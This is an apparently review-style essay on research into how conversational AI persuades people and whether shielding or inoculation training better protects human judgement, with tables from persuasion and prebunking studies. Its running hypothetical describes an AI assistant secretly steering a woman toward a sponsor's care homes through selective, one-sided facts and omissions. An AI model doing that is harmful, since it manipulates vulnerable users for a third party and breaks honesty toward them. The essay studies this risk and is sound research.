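# Shielding People from AI Persuasion or Training Them to Resist It

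## Two ways to protect judgement, and how conversational AI changes minds

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can change what people believe, value and do, and in written conversation they now do it better than human experts. There are two broad ways to protect people. One is to keep persuasive content away from them or reduce how much they see. The other is to leave them exposed but try to make them harder to persuade wrongly. The two can be combined, but they have different drawbacks, which matter most when a person is still working out what is right.

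Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her mother, who has dementia, into a care home, having promised her years ago that she would never have to live in one. She talks it over with a patient, well-informed AI assistant, run by a company that has a deal with a chain of care homes and has instructed the assistant to steer people towards them. Shielding her might mean a rule that forbids assistants to take sides in such conversations, or a filter that removes advocacy from the replies. She would still get facts such as prices and visiting hours, but no sales pitch. Strengthening her judgement would mean telling her beforehand that the assistant is meant to promote these homes, showing her how a one-sided case is put together, or having her practise answering one. She would then hear the whole pitch and have to evaluate it herself.

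Now suppose the pitch contains a good argument, that the daughter's promise was really to look after her mother, who is now falling twice a week at home. The filter removes this argument along with everything else. The trained daughter hears it, but if her training has taught her to distrust anything that sounds like a case for care homes, she will dismiss it too.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the two defences

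Here, persuasion means changing what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, notes that some authors use the word only for fair means. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad sense, partly because a person or an AI instructed to change someone's mind is likely to use both.

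Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Simon (2026) makes much the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, and adds that people can reject a reason once they have inspected it. Jones and Bergen describe a test based on how the person sees the change afterwards. Someone persuaded by reasons understands how and why her belief changed and endorses the new one, while someone who was manipulated feels "played" when she finds out and cannot make sense of her own motives.

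The distinction is clear enough in theory but hard to apply. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise but also shames the client about her body. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts, which matters more for AI. The care-home assistant could tell the daughter how often people with dementia fall at home but leave out how often they fall in care homes. Each statement would be true and open to inspection. Reasonable people will disagree about whether she has been manipulated, and any defence that depends on separating honest argument from manipulation needs a way to settle such cases.

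Insulation means protecting people by reducing the persuasive content that reaches them. Resistance training means trying to make people harder to persuade wrongly while they remain exposed to that content. It includes warnings, practice, and inoculation, which exposes people in advance to a weakened form of an argument or tactic together with its refutation. The word "wrongly" matters because someone who could never be persuaded of anything would resist every manipulator but would also be unable to learn from anyone.

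That drawback is tolerable in some parts of life. Someone who ignores every phone advertisement misses a few bargains, and if she buys a bad phone she soon finds out. Moral choices can seldom be checked this way. The daughter cannot try both options and see which was right, so she relies largely on other people's reasons to discover whether she has misunderstood her own promise. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which "no force except that of the better argument" should count. A defence suited to moral reflection has to let better arguments through while blocking other kinds of influence. Even this may fall short, because El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that perfectly rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks a crucial fact. Their example is a person who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal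 and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The attitude shift is the change in that number. Researchers usually compare it with the change in a control group that has an unrelated conversation, since people's answers drift a little anyway. If average agreement ends at 58 among people who talked to a persuasive AI and at 50 in an otherwise similar control group, the AI has produced a shift of 8 points.

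Whether 8 points is a lot depends partly on how widely people's answers vary. The effect size d accounts for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of answers around the average. A shift of 8 points gives d = 0.4 if the standard deviation is 20, but d = 0.25 if it is 32. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Two recent experiments show the difference that spread makes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a gap of 6.8 points between two groups, which came to d = 0.25. In one arm of *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, a fall of 9.1 points came to d = 0.46. The second effect is only a third larger in points but nearly twice as large in d, because answers in that study varied less.

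Both figures are averages, so a shift of 8 points can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides. These outcomes are very different for someone in the daughter's position.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, and software then matched them live with an AI or human persuader without telling them which. They exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant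 then rated the proposal again.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human side several advantages. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to do research in advance. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows shifts in points on the 0–100 scale, relative to a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

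| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

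In the first two experiments, the AI's effect was 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap, in part by coaching 43 of the debaters. They had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance. In the same experiment, the gap between them and the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

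Slowing the AI down and shortening its answers had a much larger effect. The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of under two points either way.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums are tiny, but the donations were real. The AI had different instructions in this experiment, to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because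 *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour are uncorrelated. Packing a conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. Testing a defence only on opinions may therefore reveal little about what people will do.

Most of the change did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments, most of whom had had their conversations ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions, but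 less so for the daughter, who may sign a contract with the care home the same evening.

The results may also not apply to her because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the experiments covered only text. A family friend, or a doctor she has known for years, might do better against the AI than a debating champion did. Simon also doubts that AI's skill at persuasion will easily turn into influence in the wider world. Still, the study matters for designing defences because it offers a clue about where the AI's advantage comes from.

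### Facts in bulk

Holding the AI to human speed and length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the constrained AI fell most on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Ratings of whether they felt understood fell only about half as far. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a human made no clear difference.

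This agrees with earlier and larger experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people talk to 19 language models and randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values, which psychologists had expected to work well, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

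The amount an AI says may not fully explain how persuasive it is. The constraint changed the AI's speed and the length of its messages together, so we can't tell which mattered more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gave several models the same instruction to use information and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. The instruction helped some models slightly and made one, GPT-4.1, clearly less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims without making it measurably less persuasive, while forbidding it to use facts reduced its persuasive effect by about 7 points.

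These results conflict less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues plot the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds about the same amount of persuasion, and the tenth claim adds more than the thirtieth. If the curve also holds for conspiracy theories, which is a guess, removing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by between one and two points, probably too little for *Just the Facts* to detect. It seems most likely that an AI persuades largely by having relevant facts ready, that more facts help with diminishing returns, and that even a concise AI has more facts ready than a person does.

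### What a defence would have to counter

The most obvious difficulty is the number of claims. Thirty-seven in a quarter of an hour is more than two a minute, too fast for the daughter to check while she is also trying to think about her mother. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why a larger number of claims persuades. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits this listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, the claims themselves persuade the daughter, and some of them may deserve to. In the third, she is persuaded by the length of the list and would do well to discount it.

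The facts that AI presents are also selective and sometimes false. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or invented things (a correlation of 0.05). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for a true answer helped AI persuaders much less than it helped human ones. Humans succeeded 59% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 34% when arguing for a false one, while AI persuaders succeeded 81% and 71% of the time.

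Misleading omissions are a harder problem, and scoring claims as true or false does not catch them. A checker could go through the care-home assistant's statements one at a time, pass all of them, and miss the omission that misled the daughter. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the AI a side, so leaving things out could help it make its case. Defending against such omissions requires some idea of what the other side would have said.

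Tailoring worries the public more than either of these, though the evidence for it is weaker. An AI that knows a person's politics or temperament could choose the argument that will work on that person. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 told Republicans that a universal basic income would spur growth and innovation, and told Democrats that it would reduce inequality. But in the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about the listener, such as an initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the evidence that personalisation adds to AI persuasion as mixed, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, such as signalling that a message is meant for the listener or matching its content to her concerns.

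A profile might also add so little because a conversation already adapts to the listener, as the AI reads each reply before writing the next message. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one comparison, and 52% in another. Part of that gap may be due to length, since a conversation contains more words. But if some of it comes from answering the listener's own objections, keeping personal data from an AI will not remove the tailoring that matters. The daughter, for example, will tell the assistant about the promise herself in her first message.

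The last difficulty is how listeners respond to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against whatever the person thought, but some people believed they were talking to another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They wrote fewer sentences with "but" or "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

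Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they cannot persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. When people have to answer an objection, they come up with new reasons for what they already think, which makes them harder to persuade. The experiments support this account fairly well. Participants argued more, and the AI label lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer.

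This effect is separate from that of the volume of facts, since the replies came from the same model whatever the label, and the two effects may well add up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less room to evaluate claims and think of objections. One of their results fits this idea poorly, because attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, yet the AI's effects faded no faster than those of human persuaders.

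The daughter might not hold back as Tomaino's participants did, since few people have deep convictions about the best time to exercise. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), a piece from the University of Michigan, reports that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. Disliking a chatbot does not make people immune to its persuasion, but it hardly suggests that they listen passively. Reluctance to argue may also reflect openness. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the researcher Tormala says that people are more willing to engage with opposing views from an AI because they think it has no bias and no intent to persuade. They would be wrong about the care-home assistant. Yet moral reflection needs a willingness to hear the other side, and arguing back protects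 whatever view a person started with, good or bad. Training that only made the daughter more combative might save her from the sales pitch but leave her holding to the letter of a promise that her mother, if she could still weigh it, would release her from.

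## How inoculation works

Psychologists have studied inoculation for more than sixty years. It aims to give people an answer to a particular argument or tactic before they encounter it at full strength, which is a narrower goal than making them argumentative.

The idea grew out of research during the Second World War. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews the early research, describes how the US Army hired psychologists to keep soldiers from assuming that the war would soon be over. The psychologists compared one-sided messages with messages that gave both sides, and in 1953 Lumsdaine and Janis showed that people who had heard both sides resisted later propaganda better. The reason was unclear, so William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out to separate the effects of hearing reasons for one's own view and hearing objections to it answered.

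### Beliefs that nobody disputes

McGuire needed beliefs that people had never had to defend, and after much testing he found them in everyday health advice. He called these beliefs cultural truisms. They included the beliefs that it is a good idea to brush your teeth after every meal and that mental illness is not contagious. About three-quarters of the students he tested gave such statements the highest rating on a 15-point scale.

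In McGuire's first experiment, run with Demetrios Papageorgis and published in 1961, students came to two sessions, two days apart, thinking they were taking a test of analytical skill. In the first session they worked on defences of several truisms. A supportive defence gave only reasons in favour of the truism, while a refutational defence raised arguments against it and answered them. In the second session the students read an essay attacking the truism, with stronger versions of the arguments that the refutational defence had answered, and then rated their beliefs. Each student took part in several conditions, with a different truism in each.

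With no attack, average belief was 12.62. A single essay attacking the belief lowered the average to 6.64, below the middle of the scale, among students who had no defence. Giving students supportive reasons beforehand hardly helped, as belief still fell to 7.39. Among students who had already seen the arguments refuted, belief fell only to about 10.3, so refutation prevented roughly three-fifths of the fall.

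In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) then tested what happens when the attacker uses arguments that nobody has refuted. This time 168 students read all the messages, each about 600 words long, in one two-hour session. The table shows average belief on the 15-point scale in both experiments.

| Defence before the attack | Attack two days later | Attack in the same session |
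|---|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.62 | 12.44 |
| No defence | 6.64 | 9.94 |
| Supportive reasons only | 7.39 | 10.54 |
| Refutation of the arguments in the attack | 10.3 | 12.16 |
| Refutation of other arguments | Not tested | 9.96 |
| Supportive reasons, and refutation of the arguments in the attack | Not tested | 11.51 |
| Supportive reasons, and refutation of other arguments | Not tested | 11.25 |

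In the single-session experiment, refutations alone protected students almost completely against the arguments they addressed, but not at all against new ones. Students who also read reasons supporting their beliefs resisted new arguments nearly as well as familiar ones. McGuire gave some students the same defences after the attack instead of before it, and the results were much the same.

Without an attack, supportive reasons raised belief more than refutation did, to 14.3 in the first experiment. But the students who seemed most secure in their beliefs were among the easiest to persuade out of them, which Vinson calls the "paper tiger" effect. Judging the defences by how convinced people were at the end of the lesson would therefore have favoured the less effective one.

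Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities and two truisms, the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. After the attack, belief fell by 2.22 points with no defence, 2.40 with supportive reasons and 1.40 with inoculation. The pattern resembles McGuire's, though all the falls are much smaller. Inoculation's advantage over no defence came mainly from the education topic. On antibiotics, where Fransen and colleagues reused sixty-year-old texts, the advantage was small enough to be chance.

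### A body raised without germs

McGuire explained these results with a medical analogy. Someone raised in a germ-free environment looks healthy but is vulnerable to the first serious virus she meets, because her body has never had to make antibodies. A small dose of weakened virus can make her immune, but good food and vitamins cannot. McGuire thought that people similarly avoid arguments against their beliefs, and that in these "aseptic" surroundings they stay confident without learning to answer objections. He thought supporting arguments do little for them because they see no need for any.

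This was the original argument against relying on insulation. Suppose a filter had removed every argument for care homes from everything the daughter read. She would be certain that her mother should stay at home, but someone who could argue the opposite might change her mind in an afternoon.

McGuire's experiments do not fully support the analogy. He had no comparison group of people who had grown up hearing attacks on toothbrushing, so he could not show that shelter made these beliefs fragile. It would take separate evidence to show that sheltering people from persuasion makes them easier to persuade. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, doubted that students were as unprepared as McGuire assumed. When she asked students to argue against truisms, they produced about as many arguments as they did against more disputed statements. But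 inventing an objection is easier than answering one, and Foster also notes that about half the students in McGuire's first experiment produced one argument or none when they had to write a defence without an outline.

Beliefs can also stop being truisms over time. When Vinson tested the toothbrushing belief in 1978, only a quarter of the ratings were at the top of the scale. Pryor and Steinfatt, whose work Vinson was following up, had found that supportive reasons now protected McGuire's old truisms as effectively as refutation did. McGuire had predicted that people with an openly controversial belief would make better use of supportive reasons, because they would already know that others might attack it. The daughter already knows that there is a case for care homes, so a defence designed to shake people out of complacency may help her less than it helped students who had never thought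 about toothbrushing.

### From threat to rehearsal

One of McGuire's messages, about the belief that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year, shows how the process should work. In the opening paragraph, students read that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. Researchers call this element threat, meaning a person's realisation that her belief is open to attack. Fransen and colleagues point out that a threat can be explicit, such as a warning of an attack, or implicit, since meeting an unexpected counterargument can be enough.

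The threat should motivate the student to defend a belief she has always taken for granted. She then reads two counterarguments: yearly check-ups would swamp medical services, and they would interfere with specialisation among doctors. These are weak at this point because they are brief and the message has already described them as mistaken. Two paragraphs of apparently factual refutation follow. Researchers call this combination of counterarguments and refutation "refutational pre-emption". It gives the student material for a defence and an example of how to conduct one.

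In the last step, the student, having discovered that people attack this belief, goes on thinking of reasons for it and answers to other objections. This rehearsal should protect her against arguments she has never seen refuted. In McGuire's experiment, some students next read an attack based on two different arguments, that regular check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs and that patients with symptoms put off seeing a doctor until their next appointment.

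The weakened argument has to be the right strength, one that "stimulates—without overcoming" a person's defences, as McGuire describes it in another 1961 paper. Even then, it may slightly weaken the belief it is meant to protect. In the Dutch replication, inoculated students gave the truisms an average rating of 12.91 straight after reading the message, compared with 13.13 for students who had read nothing. The difference could be due to chance, but it would account for about a quarter of inoculation's apparent advantage, since students who start lower have less far to fall.

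Evidence for the separate steps is uneven. McGuire and Papageorgis tested threat in 1962 by telling some students that an attack on their beliefs was coming. Average belief after the attack was 11.67 with the warning and 10.93 without it. Vinson reports that the whole gain came from students who had read supportive reasons. Those reasons did little by themselves but helped once students thought they might need them, as McGuire's account predicts.

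The evidence for rehearsal is weaker. Timing did matter. Refutation did nothing against new arguments when the attack followed at once, but in an experiment with a week's gap, students who had seen other arguments refuted ended at 8.70, compared with 5.73 for students with no defence. McGuire inferred that people need time to build up a case for something they have never had to argue for. But when he asked the students in that experiment to write down their own arguments, the inoculated students wrote only slightly more and slightly better ones than the others, and both differences could be chance.

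Inoculation most clearly changed how students judged the attack. Students with no defence rated its arguments' credibility at 54 out of 70 on average, while inoculated students rated it at about 46, whether or not they had seen those particular arguments refuted. So inoculated students may have resisted new arguments partly because they trusted the attacker less, without having a better answer to them. If so, inoculation risks making people suspicious in general.

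### Claims, tactics and practice

All of these inoculate against particular claims, and most are passive, meaning the person only reads or watches. In an active inoculation, the person produces some of the defence. McGuire's active version was a sheet of paper with a truism at the top, a one-sentence argument against it, and space to write a reply.

In the first experiment, reading refutations worked better than writing them. Students who read them ended at about 11.3 after the attack, while those who wrote their own ended at about 9.3. McGuire's explanation was that readers are given good answers, while beginners who have to write their own face a worrying argument and often have nothing to say against it. In a later experiment, the attack used new arguments, and students who had written refutations did better than those who had read them. Someone else's answers are of little use against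 an argument they don't fit, so the effort of working out one's own may matter more there. This is relevant to the daughter because nobody can predict everything an AI will say to her.

A dementia charity might use passive inoculation by giving a woman whose mother has dementia a page to read before she opens the AI assistant: "You may hear that your mother would be safer in a care home because she falls at home. People fall in care homes too, so ask for the rate of falls in both." For active inoculation, the charity would give her only the argument about falls and ask her to write the rebuttal herself.

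Inoculation against a tactic deals with the way a persuader argues, whatever the subject. The passive form might be a short explanation, with an example from car sales, of how a seller can mislead with true facts by describing the risks of only one option. In the active form, the daughter could play the seller and choose the facts for a one-sided pitch herself. The online game *Bad News* similarly teaches people how fake news works by having them produce it. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025) classes the game as active inoculation against techniques, and describes a study by Maertens in which people who had played it rated fake headlines as less reliable. Games like this are a form of prebunking, which means using inoculation to defend people against misinformation they have not yet encountered.

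Each kind has a drawback that the other avoids. Whoever writes an inoculation against a claim has to know in advance which claims will come up and which side is right. The second judgement can easily be wrong. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. The students he protected best would have been the slowest to accept the change in advice. The problem is greater in a moral question such as the daughter's. She has not yet settled on a belief to protect, so a charity that inoculates her against the case for care homes makes part of the decision for her.

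Teaching people about tactics lets them draw their own conclusions, and one lesson can apply to thousands of claims. But Fransen and colleagues doubt that it works in the same way as McGuire's inoculation, or even that it should be called inoculation. McGuire's students were supposed to strengthen a belief by thinking of reasons for it, whereas people taught about tactics only learn to recognise suspicious messages. Researchers therefore tend to measure how reliable people think a message is, but a message can still influence someone who judges it unreliable.

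*Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to this worry. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers inoculated people against messages from dubious experts, then measured what they chose to read and how accurate their beliefs were. The inoculation made people less likely to read unreliable sources, but it failed to neutralise the misinformation itself. The daughter, similarly, might learn to avoid assistants with a commercial sponsor but be no better prepared if she talks to one anyway.

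### Pooled results and the puzzle of threat

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains, who later worked on the Dutch replication, pooled 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculation increased resistance by a little over d = 0.4 compared with no treatment and by roughly d = 0.2 compared with supportive messages. Both effects are modest by the usual conventions. In the replication, inoculation's advantage over no treatment was 0.8 points on the 15-point scale, about the same size as in the pooled tests.

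In the pooled data, inoculation protected people equally well whether the attacker used the arguments they had seen refuted or different ones. This is the most useful result for a defence against AI. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an unconstrained AI contained 37 checkable claims on average, so protection limited to the refuted arguments would be unlikely to work.

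But Banas and Rains also found that inoculations that aroused more threat did not produce significantly more resistance. This is a problem for the standard account, which uses threat to explain protection against new arguments. A refutation only answers the argument it addresses, and on this account people prepare for others because they have realised their belief is vulnerable. Without the threat, it is hard to see why learning to answer the point about overcrowded clinics should help anyone answer the point about hypochondria. The timing did not fit the account either, because people should need time to rehearse, yet protection was as strong immediately as after a moderate delay. It weakened after about two weeks.

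One reply is that researchers have measured the wrong thing. McGuire used "threat" to mean something that moves people to prepare a defence, but a questionnaire may record only how anxious they feel, and an anxious person may do nothing. *Inoculation theory* (2024), a review of the field, cites a 2017 study by Banas and Adam Richards that examined whether the threat in inoculation is apprehension or a motivation to defend one's attitudes. The review also describes researchers moving beyond threat and refutation to other influences, including emotions. That may improve the theory, but it also implies that the original two parts do not explain enough.

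The pooled studies may also have been unable to detect an effect of threat. Any message that raises a counterargument carries some implicit threat, so nearly all inoculations include some, and comparing more threat with less does not show what would happen with none. McGuire was the one who had varied threat deliberately, but the 54 tests included none of his because his reports lacked the necessary statistics. His results are mixed. The warning in the 1962 experiment helped only students with supportive reasons, not those who had read refutations, which fits the idea that refutation already carries enough threat. Yet in another of his experiments, students with refutational defences resisted more when the threat was high than when it was low.

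Inoculation seems to protect people against arguments they have not met, but nobody has shown why. Two explanations remain plausible, and they have different consequences for someone who is still undecided. If inoculated people resist better because they have thought harder about the question, a good new argument should still persuade them. If they resist better because they believe the other side less, as McGuire's credibility scores suggest, they may reject a good argument as readily as a bad one.

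These experiments also differ from a conversation with an AI. McGuire's students read an authoritative-sounding essay, and he warned that it would be risky to generalise from this to attacks by friends or by an authority who was physically present. An essay cannot answer a reader's objections. But if the daughter tells the assistant that people fall in care homes too, it can reply at once with a figure for the homes it is promoting.

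## Whether inoculation blocks bad arguments or all arguments

Much of the evidence on inoculation covers only how people respond to bad content, so it cannot show whether they also come to reject good arguments. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, reports that inoculation made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35). This could happen because people learned to recognise misleading content or because they became suspicious of everything. Researchers have to compare responses to misleading and sound content to find out which explanation is right. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it apart from reliable information.

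### Separating discernment from suspicion

The standard tool for this is signal detection theory. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator has to decide whether each blip on the screen is a plane or static. She can catch more planes by getting better at reading the screen or by sounding the alarm at fainter blips, but the second method will also raise more false alarms.

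Suppose the daughter reads 100 manipulative arguments and 100 sound ones about care homes, and flags those she thinks are manipulative. Let H be the share of manipulative arguments she flags, and F the share of sound arguments she wrongly flags. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.30) = −0.52. Then:

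Discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Discernment is zero if she flags the same share of manipulative and sound arguments, and it grows as the shares move apart. Response bias is zero if she misses manipulative arguments as often as she flags sound ones, and negative if she leans towards suspicion. (Many researchers instead count accepted true items as hits, which reverses the sign of c.) The table shows two ways she might change after training.

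| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| More discerning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |

Training that makes a person more suspicious might lead her to catch ten more manipulative arguments but also reject twelve more sound ones, leaving her no better at telling them apart. Training that makes her more discerning might lead her to catch five more manipulative arguments and reject five fewer sound ones. A researcher who looked only at the manipulative arguments would prefer the first kind of training, because she catches more of them.

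Suspicion does more harm when most of the arguments people hear are sound. If only 100 of 1,000 arguments are manipulative, the same shift makes people reject ten more of them, but also 108 more sound ones. People may also be too suspicious already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, but in 203 comparisons they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news.

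### The dispute over inoculation games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied signal detection theory to five published studies of two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player gathers followers using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and teaches three techniques behind false claims about COVID-19. In the original studies, people rated true and fake news on a 7-point scale before and after playing. One of the five papers left out the ratings of true news.

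Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discernment by the AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen fake one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discernment. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 (d = 0.17), while the tendency to call items false also rose (d = 0.40). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discernment and only made people more inclined to call news false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reports much the same pattern in new data.

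The results favor the games slightly more than that conclusion implies. AUC rose slightly in seven of the eight groups of players and stayed level in the other. The average rise was about 0.02, compared with almost nothing in the five control groups, although in one study the control group improved nearly as much as the players. A rise of 0.02 corresponds to roughly 0.1 of d′, a third of the real gain in the example above. The increase in suspicion was much clearer than the rise in AUC. Several of the groups had fewer than 100 people, far too few to detect such a small change in AUC.

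The researchers who developed these methods responded with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious. Stafford thinks this is strong evidence, but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Pooling them will not remove a flaw they all share. For example, the fake items might have clearer signs of falsehood than real misinformation does, so people could learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging what they actually read.

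An independent pooled analysis supports the critics. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined data from 30 experiments on several kinds of training. They found that inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, effectively zero, and made people more suspicious by about 0.10 on the c scale.

| | Data | Source of the experiments | Discernment | Suspicion |
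|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | 5 studies of two games | Inoculation researchers | Little or no gain | Rose |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos, 37,025 people | Their own research group | Improved | No increase |
| Sun and colleagues | 30 experiments on many kinds of training, 30,530 people | Various teams | No gain | Rose |

These results may be compatible on discernment. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues had received an inoculation, so the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range for the change in d′ is −0.13 to 0.14, which includes a gain of 0.1. Simchon and colleagues had far more inoculated people and could have detected a gain that the smaller analyses missed.

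The disagreement over suspicion is harder to explain, but the choice of test items probably accounts for part of it. In one study that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, *Bad News* made players considerably more suspicious of one set of news items but hardly more suspicious of another. The largest study used only five items, including three fake ones that the researchers wrote to illustrate techniques from the game. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), warns that a test with a high proportion of false items can itself make people more sceptical. Maertens (2020) reports that the average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 among 58 players of *Bad News*, but calls the measure unreliable because it used so few items.

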